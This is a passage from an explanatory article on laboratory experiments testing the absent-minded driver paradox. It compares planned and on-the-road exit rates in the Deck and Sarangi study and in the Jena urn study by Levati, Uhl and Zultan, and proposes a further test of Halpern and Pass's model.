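In the planning stage, which came last, the students saw four maps without a time limit and made one choice for each, which applied at both exits. The instructions compared this to programming a futuristic car that doesn't know where it is on the highway. On the map that pays $1, $5 and $2, only 24% programmed the car to take the road they had ended up on earlier. Another 54% programmed it to stay on the highway but had taken the first exit themselves. Deck and Sarangi count these students as caught in the paradox.

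However, the students had not revised a plan, because they made it after the trip. The two stages also offered different options. A programmed car can never take the second exit, so the best program for this map is to stay, which pays $2. On the road, a student can mix her choices, and she does best by exiting a third of the time, which pays $2.33 on average. Someone who followed that mixture perfectly would take the first exit on a third of her trips and still program the car to stay afterward.

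### An urn filled before and during the trip

*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) removed this difference by letting people randomize in the same way in both stages. The 144 participants, all students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". In the planning stage, the computer drew a ball at the first junction and, if it was a "continue" ball, put it back and drew again at the second. The driver's best plan is therefore to mark about 33 balls "exit".

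Each student first filled one urn for each of 56 maps, which showed 14 sets of payoffs on four background colours. After finishing, the students received instructions for a second stage, in which every map appeared twice and they filled a new urn for one junction each time. Sixteen additional maps brought this stage to 144 decisions. Levati and colleagues set no time limit because they wanted deliberate choices, and they relied on the number of similar maps to make the students forget.

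For half of the students, the first urn they filled for a map applied at the first junction and the second urn at the second. These students could reasonably suspect that a map late in the session was on its second showing. For the other half, the computer decided at random which urn went to which junction, so even a student who recognised a map couldn't tell which junction she was choosing for. This random assignment is close to Gilboa's game with one person playing both roles. Half of each group also guessed which junction they were at and bet on the guess.

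As in Deck and Sarangi's experiment, a student who had exited at the first junction still made a second choice. This changes how likely the student should think it is that they are at each junction, but not which urn is best, because a choice with no effect adds the same amount to the value of every urn. The predictions for the original driver therefore still apply.

The table shows exit rates for three of the ten maps on which planning and acting should conflict. The first map has the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. In the student rows, the first number is the average in the planning stage and the second is the average on the road.

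| Exit rate, % | Payoffs 0, 40, 10 | Payoffs 20, 50, 30 | Payoffs 30, 50, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 33 | 25 | 75 |
| Time-consistent plan | 56 | 50 | 83 |
| Best plan after one revision | 67 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Students, fixed order | 23, then 47 | 36, then 50 | 55, then 69 |
| Students, fixed order with guesses | 22, then 56 | 37, then 58 | 60, then 72 |
| Students, random order | 20, then 24 | 36, then 42 | 59, then 70 |
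| Students, random order with guesses | 26, then 31 | 39, then 44 | 63, then 70 |

On all ten maps and in all four versions, the students exited more often on the road than they had planned to. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 37 of the 40 cases. Levati and colleagues conclude that people who cannot commit themselves to a plan are prone to the inconsistency that Piccione and Rubinstein described.

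The effect is much weaker when the order is random, with the average probability of continuing falling by 15%, compared with 31% when the order is fixed. For the driver's own payoffs, the rise from 20% to 24% could easily be chance. Part of the larger effect may come from students using the time to guess where they were, and those in the fixed-order groups did exit more as the session went on. But this can't explain the whole effect, because a student who always knew her position would continue at the first junction and exit at the second on all three maps. Her exit rate would be 50%, which would lower the rate on the third map, but the observed rate there rose.

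Under Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, a driver should put more "exit" balls in this urn if the other has too few. On the first map, the students had planned to exit less often than the best plan does, so someone who expected to choose that way at the other junction was right to exit more at this one. The second map provides better evidence against the test. There the students had planned to exit too often, so under the test they should have exited less, but they exited even more. These are averages over people with different plans, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

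Mistakes also cost participants little. On the first map, the time-consistent plan earns about 1.5 points less per trip than the best plan, a difference worth roughly one euro cent.

### Acting as if at the second junction

The students' choices on a map with no conflict give a clue to what they were thinking. The map pays 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end, so the best plan is to exit at once. In the planning stage the students put an average of 2 "continue" balls in the urn, but on the road they put in 23. Continuing makes sense only at the second junction, where 30 is better than 10. A driver who always exits never gets there, so Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation gives him no reason to continue.

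Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew which junction they were at, and the students' guesses support this. With the driver's payoffs and a random order, students exited 41% of the time when they guessed they were at the second junction and 25% of the time when they guessed the first. Their guesses were no better than chance, and most students seem to have known this, since they chose the safest of three bets about 81% of the time. Those who chose riskier bets tended to exit more often.

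On most maps, this habit is hard to distinguish from the driver's reasoning, because his apparent gain from revising also comes entirely from the possibility that he is at the second junction. The two can be distinguished on the map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where the habit fits better. So the students probably did not choose their exit rates by calculating a junction value.

Even if they had, this would not make the calculation correct, because an experiment can show what people naturally assume about the other junction but not whether that assumption is justified. Levati and colleagues asked participants only where they thought they were. To find out whether participants share Lipman's assumption that a new plan would also apply later, researchers would have to ask them what they expected to do at the other junction.

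### A driver who never saw the first junction

The students in Jena made a plan before the trip by filling urns, which earned their own payoffs. In the second stage they filled new urns for further payoffs, so they were not revising the plan in the ordinary sense. The order of the stages is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because Deck and Sarangi put the trip before the plan and also found more exiting on the road.

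In both experiments, a map appeared at every junction on every trip and prompted a new choice. Halpern and Pass's case for the revised coin requires that such prompts be rare and that the new coin be used for the rest of the trip, so neither experiment tests it.

Experimenters could test Halpern and Pass's model by having a computer drive with the planned urn and sometimes stop at a junction to offer the participant a new urn for the rest of the trip. The best plan for such a trip follows from the model, so the experimenters would have an undisputed answer to compare with people's choices. They also would not need a second person or an overloaded memory, because a participant first consulted at the second junction has never seen the first.
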